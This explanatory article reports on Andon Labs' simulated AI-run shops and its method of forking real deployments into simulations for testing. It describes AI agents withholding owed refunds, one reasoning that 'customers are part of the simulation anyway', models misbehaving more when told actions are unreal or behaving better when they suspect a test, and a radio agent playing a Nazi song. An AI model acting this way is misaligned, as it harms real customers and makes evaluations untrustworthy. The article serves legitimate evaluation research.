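Simulation awareness is an agent's belief, stated or acted on, that its customers and money are not real. According to a slide in Petersson's talk, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 owed a customer a refund for a defective item during a simulated run, but reasoned that it could skip the payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Petersson called this "fair enough", since no one would have been hurt. It is unclear from the slide whether Fable paid the refund.

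The case looks a lot like the $3.50 refund that Claude Opus 4.6 promised and never sent, but the reasoning Petersson showed for Opus was mostly about cost and didn't mention a simulation.

If Fable also kept the money, the two models would look the same in a count of unpaid refunds. But Opus's reason for keeping it would apply equally to a real customer, while Fable's would no longer apply once it believed the customer was real. The count alone is therefore not enough to predict how either model would behave in a real shop.

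Andon Labs has told a model that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. Backlund told Latent Space that the model then did "even more bad stuff", though he gave no figures and didn't name the model. If this is typical, simulated shops overstate how badly unsupervised agents treat people. A real shop would then look well behaved by comparison even if its manager agent made no difference.

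The bias could also run the other way. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested might behave better than it would in a real shop, so the simulation would understate misconduct. It might also escalate less if it thinks the money is imaginary. This could explain some of the calm in recent simulated runs, but better training for long contexts is a simpler explanation.

Backlund pointed out that a model could also meet a real customer and behave as if it were still in training, because developers train models in many simulations and often tell them that the simulations are real. Petersson compared this to violence in video games, which worries people less because players can tell a game from reality. He said he wouldn't want to bet that models can.

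The simulated runs are therefore useful for showing what an unsupervised agent can do, but much less useful for estimating how often it would do it. Subtracting a real shop's incident count from a simulated shop's wouldn't isolate the effect of a manager, because the difference would also reflect human help and the agent's beliefs about its customers.

### Copying a real shop into a simulation

Andon Labs' proposed solution, which Petersson calls forking, is to start the simulation from a real shop's history. The company picks a moment in a real deployment and copies the agent with everything it has accumulated up to then. The copy then receives simulated messages and results, while the real shop carries on. Andon Labs can make as many copies as it likes and give each the same next message.

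Petersson says this greatly reduces simulation awareness. He argues that the agent can't possibly tell that anything has changed for the first few turns, since nearly all it can see really happened.

He demonstrated the method on stage with a copy of the San Francisco boutique made just before his talk. Asked whether it was in a simulation, one of the copied agents replied that it was running "a very real store" on Union Street. An agent also refused his order to delete everything on its computer. The first answer is weak evidence because these agents have been unreliable about their own circumstances, but it shows that the simulation wasn't obvious from the copy.

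In June 2026, Andon Labs' Gemini radio presenter played the Nazi marching song "Erika" for a listener. For its published test, the company copied the station as it was at the moment of the request and gave the copy to four models, 25 times each.

| Model | Share of 25 trials in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
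| GPT-5.5 | None |

The original incident showed only that a Gemini model could play the song. The trials show that for Gemini 3.5 Flash it wasn't a fluke, and that two other models are much less likely to do it. The risk for those two may still be above zero, because a model that played the song 10% of the time would refuse 25 times in a row in about 7% of such tests.

The rate found in the trials also may not apply to the model that made the mistake. Android Authority reported that the station launched with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the test used 3.5 Flash. Andon Labs may have changed the model before June, as it did at its Claude station, which went from Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

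The 25 trials also start from the same history and the same request, so they estimate how a model would respond at that moment. The results could differ for another song, a politer listener or a station with a calmer past. The models that didn't run the station had to continue from a history another model had written, which might also affect their choices.

Other developers are working on similar methods. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes using a new model to replay earlier conversations before the model is released. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, identifies realistic tool results as a central challenge. A copied shop would depend heavily on realistic results, because software would have to simulate every delivery, payment and supplier email after the copy is made.

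Research at Anthropic measured how often an AI judge mistook simulated coding sessions for real ones. In scenarios designed to tempt a model into cheating, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the simulator had access to real instructions, tools and code. The judge was still right about two-thirds of the time. In high-stakes or implausible scenarios, the task itself revealed the simulation more than its surroundings did. A request to buy a car for $1 might therefore expose a simulated copy of a shop, though it might look normal in a history full of real pranks.

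The copies can't reproduce the real shops' workers and customers. A simulated barista can object to an egg order only if someone has told it that the café has no stove. Simulated customers can post forged minutes, but they may not be as persistent as a reporter who sends 140 messages to get free snacks. The longer a copy runs after the fork, the more of its history comes from these simulated people, and the more it resembles an ordinary simulation.

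### Testing a manager with copies

Petersson's radio test changed the model and kept everything else the same. Andon Labs could test supervision in the same way, keeping the model fixed. For example, it could copy Claudius's shop as it stood the day before Cash arrived, then run some copies with Cash, some with an approval gate for purchases and some with neither, all with the same simulated customers. It could then compare the total value of the concessions and the number of alarmed messages in each group. Neither Anthropic's account of phase two nor Petersson's talk reports such a test.

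Such a test would need many copies if the failures were rare. Suppose 20% of copies melted down without a manager and 10% did with one. With 25 copies in each group, an average of five would melt down without a manager and two or three with one, and chance could easily produce that gap. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 200 copies in each group. Discounts and refunds are much more common, so fewer copies might be enough to test a manager's effect on them.

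Some questions about these shops could be studied well with simulated copies of the agents. The overnight talk between Cash and Claudius involved almost no one else, so a simulation would have few people to imitate. Andon Labs could give the forged board notes to one copy of Cash with a full context window and another with a nearly empty one, to test whether a full window made Cash give in.

The email exchange about the café's 99% discount would also be easy to replay. According to the email on Petersson's slide, the customer claimed to have been given the discount already and asked how to apply it. Mona, running on Gemini, told them to mention it to the barista at the till. Sending the same email to copies of Mona running on Gemini and GPT would compare the models without launch publicity or leftover stock affecting the result.

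Human approval would be harder to test. Software can imitate an approver who accepts every order under $80, but it's less likely to imitate a columnist who is busy, amused or curious to see a live fish arrive. A real person could review the orders from each copy, but after the first few they would expect the fish order.
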